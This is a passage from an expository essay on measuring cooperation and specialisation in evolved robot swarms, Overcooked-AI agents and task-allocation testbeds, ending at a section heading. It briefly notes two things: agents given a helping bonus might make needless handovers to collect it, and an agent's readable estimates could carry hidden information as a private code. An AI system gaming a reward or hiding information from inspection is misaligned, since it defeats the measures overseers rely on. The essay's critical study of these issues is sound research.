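Some lists never produce a finished program. If the first codon changes from 6 to 7, the remainder is 1, so the grammar requires a second rule list after the first rule, but by then all four codons have been used. The software can go back to the start and read the list again, which Fenton and colleagues call wrapping. In this case it would read the 7 again, need another rule list, and never stop. The software therefore limits the number of wraps and gives any unfinished candidate the lowest possible fitness.

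GESwarm's rules have more parts than the toy ones. Ferrante and colleagues write each rule as

$$R_i = P_i \times B_i \times A_i,$$

where $P_i$ is a set of preconditions, $B_i$ a set of behaviours and $A_i$ a set of actions. If all the preconditions hold and the robot is currently engaged in one of the behaviours, it carries out each action with a probability that also evolves. There are only three behaviours: driving towards the light, driving away from it and wandering. The actions are picking up, dropping, switching behaviour and changing an internal variable, which can serve as a simple memory. The robots can sense which area they are in and whether they are holding something. Nothing in the grammar corresponds to a dropper or a collector.

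Each run bred 100 candidates for 2,000 generations. To score a candidate, the researchers gave its rules to four identical robots, tested the team three times and counted the items that reached the nest in 5,000 seconds. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score, and the top 5% passed unchanged to the next generation. The researchers stopped after 22 runs because they had used up their three months on a computer cluster.

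People can read evolved rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. *GEESE* (Neupane, Goodrich and Mercer, 2018) shows an evolved program for a simulated ant on a food trail that amounts to "if there is food ahead, move forward, otherwise turn left". But reading one robot's rules doesn't settle how four robots will share a job. Ferrante and colleagues' eight best controllers had between 4 and 11 rules, many with probabilities attached, and every robot in a team ran the same ones. Any difference between the robots had to come from chance and from where they were, so somebody had to watch them to find out which one did what.

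### Counting the items that changed hands

The researchers' measure of specialisation is a simple fraction:

$$\text{degree of specialisation} = \frac{\text{delivered items that more than one robot handled}}{\text{all delivered items}}.$$

If a team delivers 100 items, and in 92 cases one robot dropped the item and another picked it up, the fraction is 0.92. If each robot carries its own items all the way, the fraction is 0.

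The measure requires a record of every robot that touched each item, which a simulator can supply at almost no cost. It says nothing about how long a robot keeps to one part of the job. Two robots that kept swapping jobs could still reach 1. Strictly speaking, then, it measures how far the robots split up each delivery, which biologists call task partitioning, and the name Ferrante and colleagues gave it promises slightly more. To see what individual robots were doing, they plotted each one's track along the corridor and the areas where the robots spent their time. (Trained networks have needed role measures of their own.)

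The fraction is also the same whether an item changed hands once or ten times, and that difference turned out to matter.

### What evolved

In 13 of the 22 runs, the final team delivered most of its items by partitioning. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a flat arena, no run evolved partitioning, as one would expect if the slope was what made it worthwhile.

The robots switched between jobs rather than settling into fixed ones. In one of the evolved teams, all four robots began by climbing to the source. Between 500 and 1,000 seconds later, two were working as droppers and two as collectors. Robots at the source had some probability of leaving for the bottom. If a robot on its way back up found an item in the cache, it carried the item to the nest; otherwise, it continued up the slope. Robots therefore stayed at the bottom when the cache was full and went to the top to replenish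 it when it was empty.

This is a form of stigmergy, in which agents coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings. It resembles Team C at the market stall, because what one robot does depends on what its partners have done, but here each robot gets this information from the pile of items and doesn't need to look at the others. Three of the eight best controllers used a memory variable in their rules, but none used it for the mechanism that theorists of insect colonies usually assume, in which each worker takes up a job once the need for it passes that worker's own threshold.

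In the same run, the robots started from random behaviour and were foraging as generalists after 500 generations. They developed partitioning over the next 500 generations and improved it over the remaining thousand. No team that reached a high level of partitioning went back to generalist foraging in any of the 22 runs.

The best evolved team delivered 135 items on average, compared with 144.1 for a hand-coded team of two droppers and two collectors. Ferrante and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but their $t$ of 2.01 was just below the value of about 2.02 needed for significance at the usual level. Their test assumes that the two sets of scores are equally spread out, whereas the standard deviation was 14 for the evolved team and 4.3 for the hand-coded team. Without that assumption, the same figures give a $t$ of about 3.1, so the hand-coded team was probably somewhat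 better. The evolved team still came close, even though the search that produced it began with random rules and was guided only by the team's total.

### High scores and low scores

On this slope, a high score was good evidence that the robots had divided the labour. The eight evolved teams that delivered more than about 100 items all relied heavily on partitioning, which accounted for 92% of their deliveries on average. Across all 22 teams, fitness rose both with the degree of specialisation ($p < 0.01$) and with the robots' average speed along the corridor ($p < 10^{-5}$). I think these results show that fitness is related to teamwork, because climbing is so slow that a team can hardly do well unless most of its robots avoid it.

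The low scores were much harder to interpret. Eight of the 13 partitioned teams were in the high-scoring group. The other five shared most of their deliveries but were still among the 14 low scorers, along with nine teams that mostly hadn't partitioned the work.

These teams failed for different reasons. Some were generalists whose robots spent much of their time climbing. Others moved badly. Some of these had evolved partitioning, and their robots passed items on in the right place but too slowly. In two teams, the robots partitioned heavily and drove at a decent speed but kept dropping items and picking them up again all over the arena.

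Those last two teams were highly specialised and respectably fast, so they looked good on the researchers' own diagnostics as well as on fitness. Ferrante and colleagues identified the fault from the behaviour itself. Counting pick-ups per delivered item would presumably have revealed it too, since a clean handover takes two pick-ups and these robots must have used many more.

With only the 22 final scores, an experimenter could have correctly separated the top eight runs from the failures, but could not have worked out how to fix the failures. Robots that move badly need better steering, and robots that juggle their items need a better rule for when to let go. A team of competent generalists may need neither, only a way out of a strategy that works tolerably well and that small mutations cannot easily improve.

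### Two equal collectors and one dropper

Ferrante and colleagues also concluded that a division of labour evolves more easily when the robots already have good dropping and collecting behaviours. Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, studied what happens when droppers and collectors evolve separately and are put together only afterwards.

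The researchers used a similar arena, with seven objects and no replacements, and neural networks instead of readable rules. Each network evolved in a robot working alone. A generalist's fitness was the number of objects it brought to the nest in four minutes. Collectors had one minute to clear objects already in the cache, and droppers had one minute to move objects from the source to the cache. The researchers ran evolution three times for each behaviour and took the best network from each run. They then tested the networks in pairs, with ten five-minute trials per pair.

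The second and third collectors, C2 and C3, had equal fitness. With D2, the best dropper, C2 formed the best of the four specialist teams the researchers tried, and C3 formed the worst.

This happened because the two collectors moved differently. C2 covered the cache fairly evenly, while C3 drove in circles on one side of it. Objects sent down by a dropper can end up anywhere in the cache, and C3 was less likely to reach the ones on the far side. Circling had been good enough during evolution because a collector started close to its objects and could pick some up almost by accident, so there was little selection against it.

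An experimenter choosing a collector by fitness could not have distinguished the one in the best team from the one in the worst. This was partly because the fitness measure was coarse; with seven objects and one trial per candidate, it could take only eight values, so ties were likely. More trials, with the objects scattered more widely, might have separated C2 from C3 before either was paired with a dropper. Three runs per behaviour are also too few to show how often such a mismatch occurs (a single generalist run took about ten days). But the result does show that a good solo score on half a task is weak evidence of performance on the whole task. The difference between the collectors appeared in the pairs' scores, and the robots' paths explained it.

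Pairs of generalists outperformed all the specialist pairs. Leopardi and colleagues think this is mainly because one specialist depends on the other. If the dropper moves six objects and the collector can manage only two, the team delivers two. Dividing the work also means that two robots have to find and grasp every object, which was difficult for these robots, whereas a generalist does it once. A specialist that strayed out of its own area also received sensor readings it had never encountered during evolution.

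### When specialists overtake generalists

*The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study of how much evolution specialists need before they are worth using. It measured the evolution budget in generations. Generalists could spend the whole budget on one behaviour, while specialists had to split it, so a budget of 300 allowed 300 generations for generalists, or 150 for droppers and 150 for collectors. This time the robots evolved in groups and pushed the objects instead of gripping them, and new objects replaced delivered ones. The researchers ran evolution five times for each behaviour and group size, and scored teams by deliveries in 60 seconds. Every specialist team was half droppers and half collectors.

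| Robots in team | Generalists matched or beat specialists up to | Where the specialists' lead was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 generations | at 2,500, but not at every larger budget |
| 4 | 300 generations | at every budget from 800 |
| 6 | 100 generations | at the crossover, but not at every larger budget |
| 8 | 30 generations | at every budget from 60 |

Specialists overtook generalists after fewer generations in larger teams. The trend is clear, but the exact crossover points for two and six robots are uncertain because the differences were not consistently statistically significant. The trend also helps reconcile the earlier results, since generalists won in the first study with teams of two after only 100 generations, well within the range where they also won here.

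Leopardi and colleagues called the eight robots generalists because they had evolved on the full task, from source to target. All eight ran the same network. With three of the evolved controllers, however, the robots divided the labour without any instruction or reward for doing so. Each robot kept to one part of the arena and avoided crossing the slope. Those that started near the source worked as droppers, and those that started near the cache or the target worked as collectors.

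These networks had no memory, so a robot's role depended on where it was. In the 2015 experiment, robots instead switched jobs as the cache filled and emptied. Relying on position may be more fragile, because if all eight robots started at the source, there might be none at the bottom to collect.

Some of the eight-robot teams had started working in a completely different way, but the change did not show in the average fitness. In the last generation, the best generalist teams averaged 8.4 deliveries with two robots, 14.0 with four, 20.0 with six and 26.0 with eight. Each extra pair of robots added about six deliveries, and the step from six robots to eight was no larger than the one before it. The scores did vary more with eight robots, and the fitness curve was still climbing after 5,000 generations, whereas those of the smaller teams had levelled off at around 1,000. These were clues to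 the change, but an experimenter might well have taken both for ordinary noise in a harder search.

The discovery also complicates the comparison in the table. At large budgets, some of the eight-robot "generalist" teams were already dividing the task, so the comparison was partly between a division of labour that the researchers imposed and one that evolved on its own.

### Two controllers under one score

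In the studies so far, either every robot ran the same controller or the researchers decided in advance what each specialist was for. In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024) instead gave ten robots one neural network and ten robots another, evolved both networks together on a single score, and left open whether the two groups would differ.

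The swarm had to find the brightest spot in a large arena. A robot could measure the light where it stood, and the distance and heading of its nearest neighbours, but it had no memory and so could not tell alone which way the light was increasing. Fitness was the average brightness at the robots' positions over the whole trial:

$$f = \frac{1}{255\,T} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n(t).$$

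$G_n(t)$ is the light level at robot $n$ at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 255, $N$ is the number of robots and $T$ is the length of the trial. If all twenty robots spend the trial at a level of 102, the fitness is 0.4. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that this score does not distinguish robots that follow the light together from robots that follow it alone.

To see what the groups were doing, they measured alignment. For each robot, they represented its own heading and the headings of the neighbours it could perceive as arrows of length 1, added the arrows, and divided the length of the result by the number of arrows. Two robots facing the same way give $2/2 = 1$, two at right angles give $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.71, and two facing opposite ways give 0. The swarm's alignment is the average over all its robots.

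In the best evolved swarm, one group (red) aligned closely and moved as a flock, while the other (green) aligned much less. Alignment alone does not show that either group helped the other, so the researchers varied how many of the twenty robots ran each network. This is similar to the removal test, except that a robot of the other kind replaces each one removed. They ran each mixture 60 times from several distances.

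| Starting point | All green | Half and half | All red |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Halfway out | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| At the distance used in evolution | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

From the distance used in evolution, a mixed swarm of red and green robots did better than twenty robots of either kind alone. Near the centre, green robots did at least as well without any red ones. Red robots were better at finding the bright spot from far away but circled it at a distance, while green robots crowded onto it once they arrived. These results come from one controller, the best of ten runs, and the other nine runs may have divided the work differently or not at all.

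The researchers used the table to let each robot choose between the two networks according to the light around it. Robots always chose the green network in the brightest area, three times out of four in medium light, and half the time in the dark. Across tests with three swarm sizes and three unfamiliar arenas, average fitness rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The gain was significant at each swarm size, but not in any individual new arena.

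## Overcooked with a partner: high reward with little mutual help

The evolved robots always worked with teammates from the same experiment. Researchers who train agents to work with people can't rely on that, because people have their own habits. Many of these researchers test their agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The kitchen is a good place to study who helps whom, because much of the help one cook can give another involves an object investigators can track.

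### The kitchen

Two chefs move around a small grid of floor squares and counters. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whoever did the work. A chef can hold only one object at a time, but can leave it on an empty counter for the other chef to pick up.

The kitchen comes in several layouts. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room. One chef can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the hatch, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, both chefs walk in a ring-shaped corridor around a long counter. Either chef can make a whole soup alone, but passing onions across the counter saves walking if the other chef picks them up.

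Forced Coordination is a case of required cooperation, meaning that no agent can complete the task alone, whereas Counter Circuit allows cooperation but does not require it. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) show in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* that determining whether a task requires cooperation is intractable in general. In kitchens this small, anyone can check by looking for a route that one agent could take from the onions to the pot and then to the hatch.

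Carroll and colleagues used the team's reward "as a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that high returns in the game depend on good coordination. This is reasonable in Forced Coordination, but in Counter Circuit a high score could come from two chefs who constantly pass onions or from two who work almost independently.

### Counting who helped whom

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to count how often one chef's action made another's possible. It describes actions in STRIPS, a notation from 1971 for planning problems. Each action $a$ has three lists of facts: $\text{pre}(a)$ must be true before the action, $\text{add}(a)$ becomes true because of it, and $\text{del}(a)$ stops being true.

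Suppose a green chef passes an onion to a blue chef in Counter Circuit.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green puts an onion on the counter | green holds the onion, the counter is empty | the onion is on the counter | green holds the onion, the counter is empty |
| Blue picks it up | the onion is on the counter, blue's hands are empty | blue holds the onion | the onion is on the counter, blue's hands are empty |
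| Blue puts it in the pot | blue holds the onion, the pot has room | the onion is in the pot | blue holds the onion |

The first action makes true a fact that the second one needs. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an interdependence. Agent $j$, the giver, acts at time $t_0$, and agent $i$, the receiver, acts $k$ steps later:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

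Here green is the giver, blue is the receiver, and the onion is the object that connects them. Taken literally, the formula requires every effect of the giver's action to be something the receiver needs. That is too strict, because putting down an onion also empties green's hands, which doesn't help blue. The software that accompanies the measure instead checks whether any of the giver's effects matches one of the receiver's preconditions.

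An interdependence need not be helpful, so Biswas and colleagues add two conditions. The first is that it must be goal-reaching, meaning that the object ends up as part of the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup that somebody serves. The investigator checks this by following the object through the rest of the record. If blue is still holding the onion when time runs out, the handover doesn't count as constructive.

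Second, the interdependence must be non-looping, which means that the giver must not later get the object back in the same state and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Suppose blue takes the onion and puts it back on the counter, and green then picks it up and cooks it. The record now contains two interdependencies, one from green to blue and one from blue to green, and the onion ends up in a soup. Both fail the non-looping condition, the first because green got the onion back and the second because green had already held it. An interdependence that is both goal-reaching and non-looping is constructive.

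The non-looping rule can also exclude real help. In a search-and-rescue example, Biswas and colleagues describe a nurse who hands a medical kit to a police officer to free up carrying space, then later takes it back and uses it on a victim. The officer helped, but the rule excludes the exchange because the kit returns to the nurse in the same state. They propose labelling the kit "passed temporarily" so that its state changes, but someone then has to decide which loops to label.

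The count also depends on which facts the investigator lists. In the rescue example, the list includes "the fire is out," so a firefighter who puts out the fire before the nurse arrives gets credit for helping. An investigator who wanted to credit a chef for stepping out of a partner's way would need to list "the corridor is clear."

### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested four published types of agent, all designed to work with partners they had never met. Each type first trains a varied population of partners and then trains the final agent to earn reward with them. The types differ mainly in how they make the population varied:

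- FCP uses partners from ordinary self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves.
- MEP adds a bonus for partners that behave differently from one another.
- HSP gives its partners built-in preferences for particular events in the kitchen, to imitate human quirks.
- COLE, from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), takes account of which partners fail to cooperate with each other.

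The agents worked with four kinds of partner: a scripted chef that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit, an exact copy of the agent, a model that had learned to imitate human players, and a person. The researchers recruited 36 people at their university, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study, and each played 16 rounds with different agents.

### The same score with ten handovers or two

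In self-play, COLE and HSP each scored 120 in Counter Circuit, or six soups at the usual 20 points per soup. The COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pair averaged 1.82.

| Agent with its copy | Counter Circuit score | Constructive | Non-constructive | Forced Coordination score | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 6.58 | 200 | 30.43 |
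| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 10.19 | 140 | 29.5 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 12.32 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

COLE and HSP had similar scores on Counter Circuit, so an engineer choosing by score would have had no reason to prefer either. The HSP chefs exchanged objects more than a dozen times, but nearly all of these exchanges were circular or achieved nothing.

With an imitation of a human player as the partner, the order was partly reversed. In Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP had the highest scores, 160 and 140, but the fewest constructive interdependencies, 4.5 and 1.05. COLE and FCP both scored 100, with 7.52 and 6.02 constructive interdependencies. MEP's count may be a copying mistake, because its constructive counts for both layouts are identical to those in the self-play table.

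With people, the agents scored less and rarely gave or received useful help in Counter Circuit.

| Agent with people | Counter Circuit score | Constructive | Forced Coordination score | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

Reward and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable stand-in for cooperation when the task requires cooperation, but a poor one otherwise.

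The high correlation follows almost directly from the recipe. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four handovers per 20 points. Dividing the four scores by five therefore predicts 11.37, 8.82, 12.11 and 7.07 constructive interdependencies, very close to the numbers in the table. So in this layout the measure mostly counts soups in a different unit, and if anything it is odd that the correlation wasn't higher. (The self-play figures fit less well. Ten soups should have needed 40 handovers, but COLE has only 30.43, so the count may have missed some.)

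The low correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, but it doesn't show that help was useless there. All four agents averaged fewer than two constructive interdependencies, so there was little variation in help to correlate with score. The best-scoring human teams had higher counts with COLE (3.79), HSP (3.5) and FCP (3.67), but MEP's best team had only 1.29 and still scored 80, the same as HSP's best.

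### Onions left on the counter

A low count of handovers could mean that neither chef tried to help, so Biswas and colleagues also recorded offers. An offer is an action that could set up an interdependence, such as putting an onion on the counter. They then calculated the percentage of each partner's offers that the agent never took up.

| Agent | Scripted chef, Counter Circuit | People, Counter Circuit | People, Forced Coordination |
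|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 88.88% | 70.05% | 38.34% |
| MEP | 75.55% | 82.39% | 39.82% |
| HSP | 100% | 80.85% | 40.58% |
| FCP | 100% | 98.41% | 36.84% |

The scripted chef is the clearest case because its intentions are known. COLE scored 36 with it and had 0.60 constructive interdependencies, while two chefs who both followed the passing strategy would have had 4.43. MEP scored 43.33 and had 0.83, compared with a possible 6.59. HSP and FCP served no soup, although the layout would have let them cook without touching the scripted chef's onions. Their scores alone showed that something had gone wrong. COLE and MEP did serve soup, but their scores don't show that they left most of their partner's onions on the counter.

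The human figures are harder to interpret because a person may put an onion down just to free their hands for a dish, and this still counts as an offer. Forced Coordination gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The agent there has no other source of onions, yet it left nearly 40% of offers unaccepted, perhaps because the pots were full or time ran out. The rates of unaccepted offers in Counter Circuit were about twice as high, so the agents there probably did ignore many offers that a willing partner would have accepted.

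The players judged their partners more favorably. After each round, they rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" from 1 to 5, and the average for Counter Circuit was 3.33, slightly above neutral. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on questionnaires. The statistical test treated 169 ratings as independent, although at most 31 people gave them, so the difference from neutral is less certain than it looks. Players may also have noticed forms of responsiveness that the count leaves out, such as an agent moving aside.

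Agents trained with many different partners still ignore an onion that would save them a walk. Biswas and colleagues point to a known difficulty called a shadowed equilibrium to explain this. Passing onions helps only if the other chef picks them up. Early in training the other chef usually doesn't, so an agent that tries passing gets less reward than one that carries its own onions. Both soon settle on carrying, and neither learns to use an onion left on the counter.

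### Rewarding agents for helping

Biswas and colleagues also tried adding their measure to the training reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times r_{\text{teaming}},$$

where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ is the reward for constructive interdependencies. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP for five million time steps with the original reward and with the modified one. Constructive interdependence rose steadily under the modified reward and hardly changed under the original. The task reward stayed about the same.

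So the agents can learn to hand things over, and they failed to do so earlier at least partly because of what training rewarded. But the new handovers didn't produce noticeably more soup, so it's doubtful how many of them were help in the ordinary sense.

This change also makes the count weaker evidence of cooperation. When agents trained only on soups pass each other onions, they have presumably learned that passing brings in soups. Agents that receive a bonus for passing may pass an onion that they could have carried to the pot just as fast. The two conditions withhold the bonus when an onion goes back and forth or never gets cooked, but agents can still collect it for a needless handover that ends in a soup.

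The weight of 0.3 may limit this. If each handover counts as one point and a soup as 20, passing all three onions adds 0.9 points to the soup, so a team that gave up many soups for the bonus would score less overall. With a larger weight, that trade might raise its score. In either case, an investigator would need a second measure that played no part in training. One could pair the retrained agents with the scripted chef and check whether they now take its onions and serve more soup. The published comparison consists of training curves, which don't show how the retrained agents would act with an unfamiliar partner.

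Other researchers have kept the ordinary reward but chosen tasks in which a high score is better evidence of teamwork. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only layouts where a high score depends on collaboration. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with partners that adapt to it, as people do, in a kitchen where every dish needs an ingredient from each chef's side. In a study with 25 people, this agent succeeded more often than the alternatives. Success in that kitchen is good evidence of joint work because neither chef can make a dish alone, but it is less useful for predicting whether the same agent would accept an onion it could have fetched itself.

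### When working separately is efficient

A low interdependence count isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks in a large kitchen with two stoves may get more done if each makes a whole meal.

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, worked out when this should be so. They adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. For two chefs, the predicted speed-up from each doing the whole job is

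$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the work that goes into step $i$, and $s_i$ is 2 if both chefs can do that step at once and 1 if they have to take turns. If there is room for two at every step, $S = 2$. If half the work happens at a single pot that only one chef can use, $S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) \approx 1.33$. The lower the speed-up, the more the team should gain by splitting the job, with one chef filling pots, say, and the other serving.

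The researchers trained pairs of agents in 3,200 different kitchens, five times in each, and kept the best-scoring pair from each kitchen. They measured specialisation on a scale from 0, where both agents did the same mix of jobs, to 1, where they had no job in common. Specialisation had a correlation of $-0.486$ with the predicted speed-up, and $-0.667$ in a smaller experiment that used only five-by-five kitchens. So agents tended to work as generalists where the layout favoured it.

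Agents in larger kitchens tended to specialise even where the formula favoured generalists. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a narrow job is easier to learn. Agents can therefore divide labour because they learned poorly, or work separately because it is efficient. The formula also doesn't account for chefs who switch jobs as they go.

In Counter Circuit, the HSP pair handed each other very little but scored as much as the COLE pair, so working separately did not put them behind. Both pairs might have scored higher with a well-practised passing routine, but we can't tell that from their scores.

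Ignoring the scripted chef is harder to excuse because that chef never cooks, so its work is wasted unless its partner picks up the onions. An agent that carries on separately is in effect working alone. The important question is whether the agent can adjust when its partner does only part of the job. *PopGen* (2026) tests this more directly by counting each step an agent performs with different partners.

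Two of the partners only plated and served soup. With them, an agent trained by self-play put no onions in the pot, while the new agent, PopPlay, put in about five per episode. Another partner filled the pots but never started them cooking. With that partner, the self-play agent fetched a dish 22.47 times per episode on average but never had soup to put in it. PopPlay also did poorly, serving only 0.72 soups on average, but it sometimes started the pot. Like the self-play agent, FCP and MEP, two of the agent types that Biswas and colleagues tested, kept to plating regardless of what their partner did.

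### Masking what an agent knows about its teammate

Records of handovers show what the chefs did, but not whether a chef used any information about the other when deciding what to do. Grupen tested this with policies that work in two stages. The first stage turns what an agent sees into estimates that a person can read, such as where the teammate is, which way it is facing and whether it has a soup. The second stage chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training rewards the agent for food delivered and separately corrects its estimates against the true values.

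Because everything passes through the list, an experimenter can overwrite one entry without changing the rest of the policy. Grupen replaced each agent's estimates about its teammate with a fixed value, such as zero, and measured how far the team's reward fell. If an agent relies on knowing where its teammate is, replacing that estimate should lower the reward substantially.

The kitchen in the main test had tomatoes, bowls and pots on both sides, so two agents could share the work or each make their own soup. Ten trained teams played 100 test episodes each, repeated with five random seeds. In one team, an agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes to and from the pot, and masking made the reward collapse. In another, the agents cooked on opposite sides of the room, and masking made no difference. The Counter Circuit scores did not reveal this distinction, but masking did, without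 anyone having to list the possible handovers.

The same test can show whether a layout requires cooperation. In a kitchen with an impassable divider, where agents had to pass items across, masking brought the reward close to zero for every team. In the open kitchen, the average loss was much smaller because the average included teams whose agents ignored their teammates and lost nothing.

Grupen then masked one estimate at a time in the teams that had coordinated. The reward fell only when the masked estimate was the direction the teammate was facing. Position would seem more useful, so the fixed value used as a mask might have confused the network. To check, Grupen substituted directions that the agent had often estimated during ordinary play, and the reward still fell. New teams trained without direction on the list of estimates came to depend instead on whether the teammate had a soup.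 Relying on a single cue may help explain why such agents do badly with strangers, who may not face the way a familiar teammate would.

Masking an agent's estimates about itself tests whether it is a free rider. If the reward doesn't fall when an agent loses track of its own position, the agent probably wasn't contributing. In one team, masking all of these estimates for an agent that never moved didn't lower the reward. In another, where only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, masking lowered the reward slightly.

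The test depends on the list containing the information the policy actually uses. An agent could in principle hide extra information in its estimates, for example by reporting a slightly wrong position as a private code. Grupen checked for this in a different game by replacing the estimates with the true values. The reward dropped slightly, so the estimates probably contained a little hidden information.

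Masking detects attention to a teammate, which is narrower than cooperation. It would not have reduced Team A's reward at the market stall, because the robots covered both sides without using any information about each other. Conversely, an agent that watches its teammate only to avoid bumping into it would lose reward under masking, even though it may never help with the soup.

### When agents learn about their partners

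Training required Grupen's policies to estimate facts about a teammate. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would learn about its partner when training rewarded it only for making soup.

The agent had a recurrent network, which keeps its memory in hidden numbers. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, because each had a separate waiting time between actions for each job. The agent could assign its partner either job at any moment, so to use a partner well, it had to infer how fast the partner was at each one.

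Three other agents served as comparisons: one had no memory, one trained with a single partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but could not assign jobs. The agents were then tested with unfamiliar partners in five small kitchens. The agent with memory, varied training partners and control over the jobs served more soup than the memoryless agent or the one trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more time on the job they were faster at.

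Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the hidden numbers held information about the partner. Each probe was a simple model that tried to predict the partner's speed at one job from a weighted sum of the hidden numbers. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than they did with random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent gained experience of its partner, and were most accurate for the agent that could assign jobs.

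The agent that trained with varied partners but had no control did worst in this comparison, below even the agent that trained with just one partner. So meeting many kinds of partner wasn't enough to make an agent keep track of them, and whether it could act on what it learned mattered more.

A successful probe shows that information is present but does not show that the agent uses it. The job assignments are better evidence of use, as is a test in which the partner's strengths changed halfway through a 600-step episode. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved its partner from preparing ingredients to serving. Overwriting the remembered speed, as Grupen overwrote a teammate's direction, would have tested this more directly.

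In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues let the agent see only its own square and whatever it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability, and some acted almost at random. An agent trained with a range of these partners served 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. They conclude that even blind agents model their partners, but soup counts only weakly support this. The agent might only have learned a routine that copes with an unreliable supply of onions, and an agent with neither sight nor memory would struggle in any kitchen.

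The researchers had to slow their agent down because, when it could act faster, it managed well enough without knowing its partner's abilities and learned a policy that took no account of them. The ignored onions in Counter Circuit may have a similar explanation. An agent there can make every soup by itself, so it may have had as little reason to learn what its partner was doing.

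## Task allocation, foraging and warehouse teams: equal scores with different amounts of wasted work

Agents can waste effort by going for the same job, as when two waiters walk to the same table and one has to turn back. Cardei and colleagues measured this waste in teams trained by nine algorithms. They found that agents in one team could clash several times as often as agents in another, even when the two teams had nearly equal returns.

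### Choosing tasks in STAT

The Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT) is a flat grid with tasks scattered over it. All the agents start from the same point and can see the whole state. A free agent picks a task, travels straight to it, works on it for a fixed number of steps and then picks another. It can't switch tasks on the way. Agents never block each other's path, so they only have to coordinate which agent takes which task.

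When several agents pick the same task in the same step, the nearest one keeps it and the others stand idle for that step. They can then choose again from the tasks that remain.

Each agent loses one point for every step in which it does not complete a task. A completed task earns 30 points, minus half a point for every ten steps elapsed, and this amount grows by 10% for each task the team has finished. A team that finishes its fourth task at step 20 therefore receives $(30 - 1) \times 1.4 = 40.6$ points for it. The reward has no term for conflicts. An idle agent loses the same one point as an agent on its way to work, so a conflict lowers the team's score only if it delays the work.

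Cardei and colleagues record four quantities:

- Assignment conflicts, $K_t$, are the tasks that more than one agent picks at step $t$.
- Forced idle time, $F_t$, is the number of agents that lose their pick and have to wait.
- Assignment diversity, $D_t$, is the number of different tasks that agents hold on to after the conflicts are resolved.
- Throughput is the number of tasks completed divided by the number of steps in the episode. A team that finishes 12 tasks in 24 steps has a throughput of 0.5.

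Suppose five free agents choose at the same moment among tasks A, B, C and D.

| Picks | Conflicts | Forced idle | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The top two rows each have one conflict, but one agent waits in the first row and three wait in the second. Forced idle time therefore shows how severe the conflicts were, which a count of them does not.

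The four measures overlap. In any one step, forced idle time is the number of choosing agents minus the diversity. Over a whole episode, diversity is nearly the same as throughput, because each finished task has exactly one final assignment, however often the agents clashed beforehand. Dividing the published throughput figures by the number of agents gives almost exactly the published diversity per agent. So in practice, STAT measures how much the agents clash and how fast they finish the work.

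### Equal returns with different amounts of waiting

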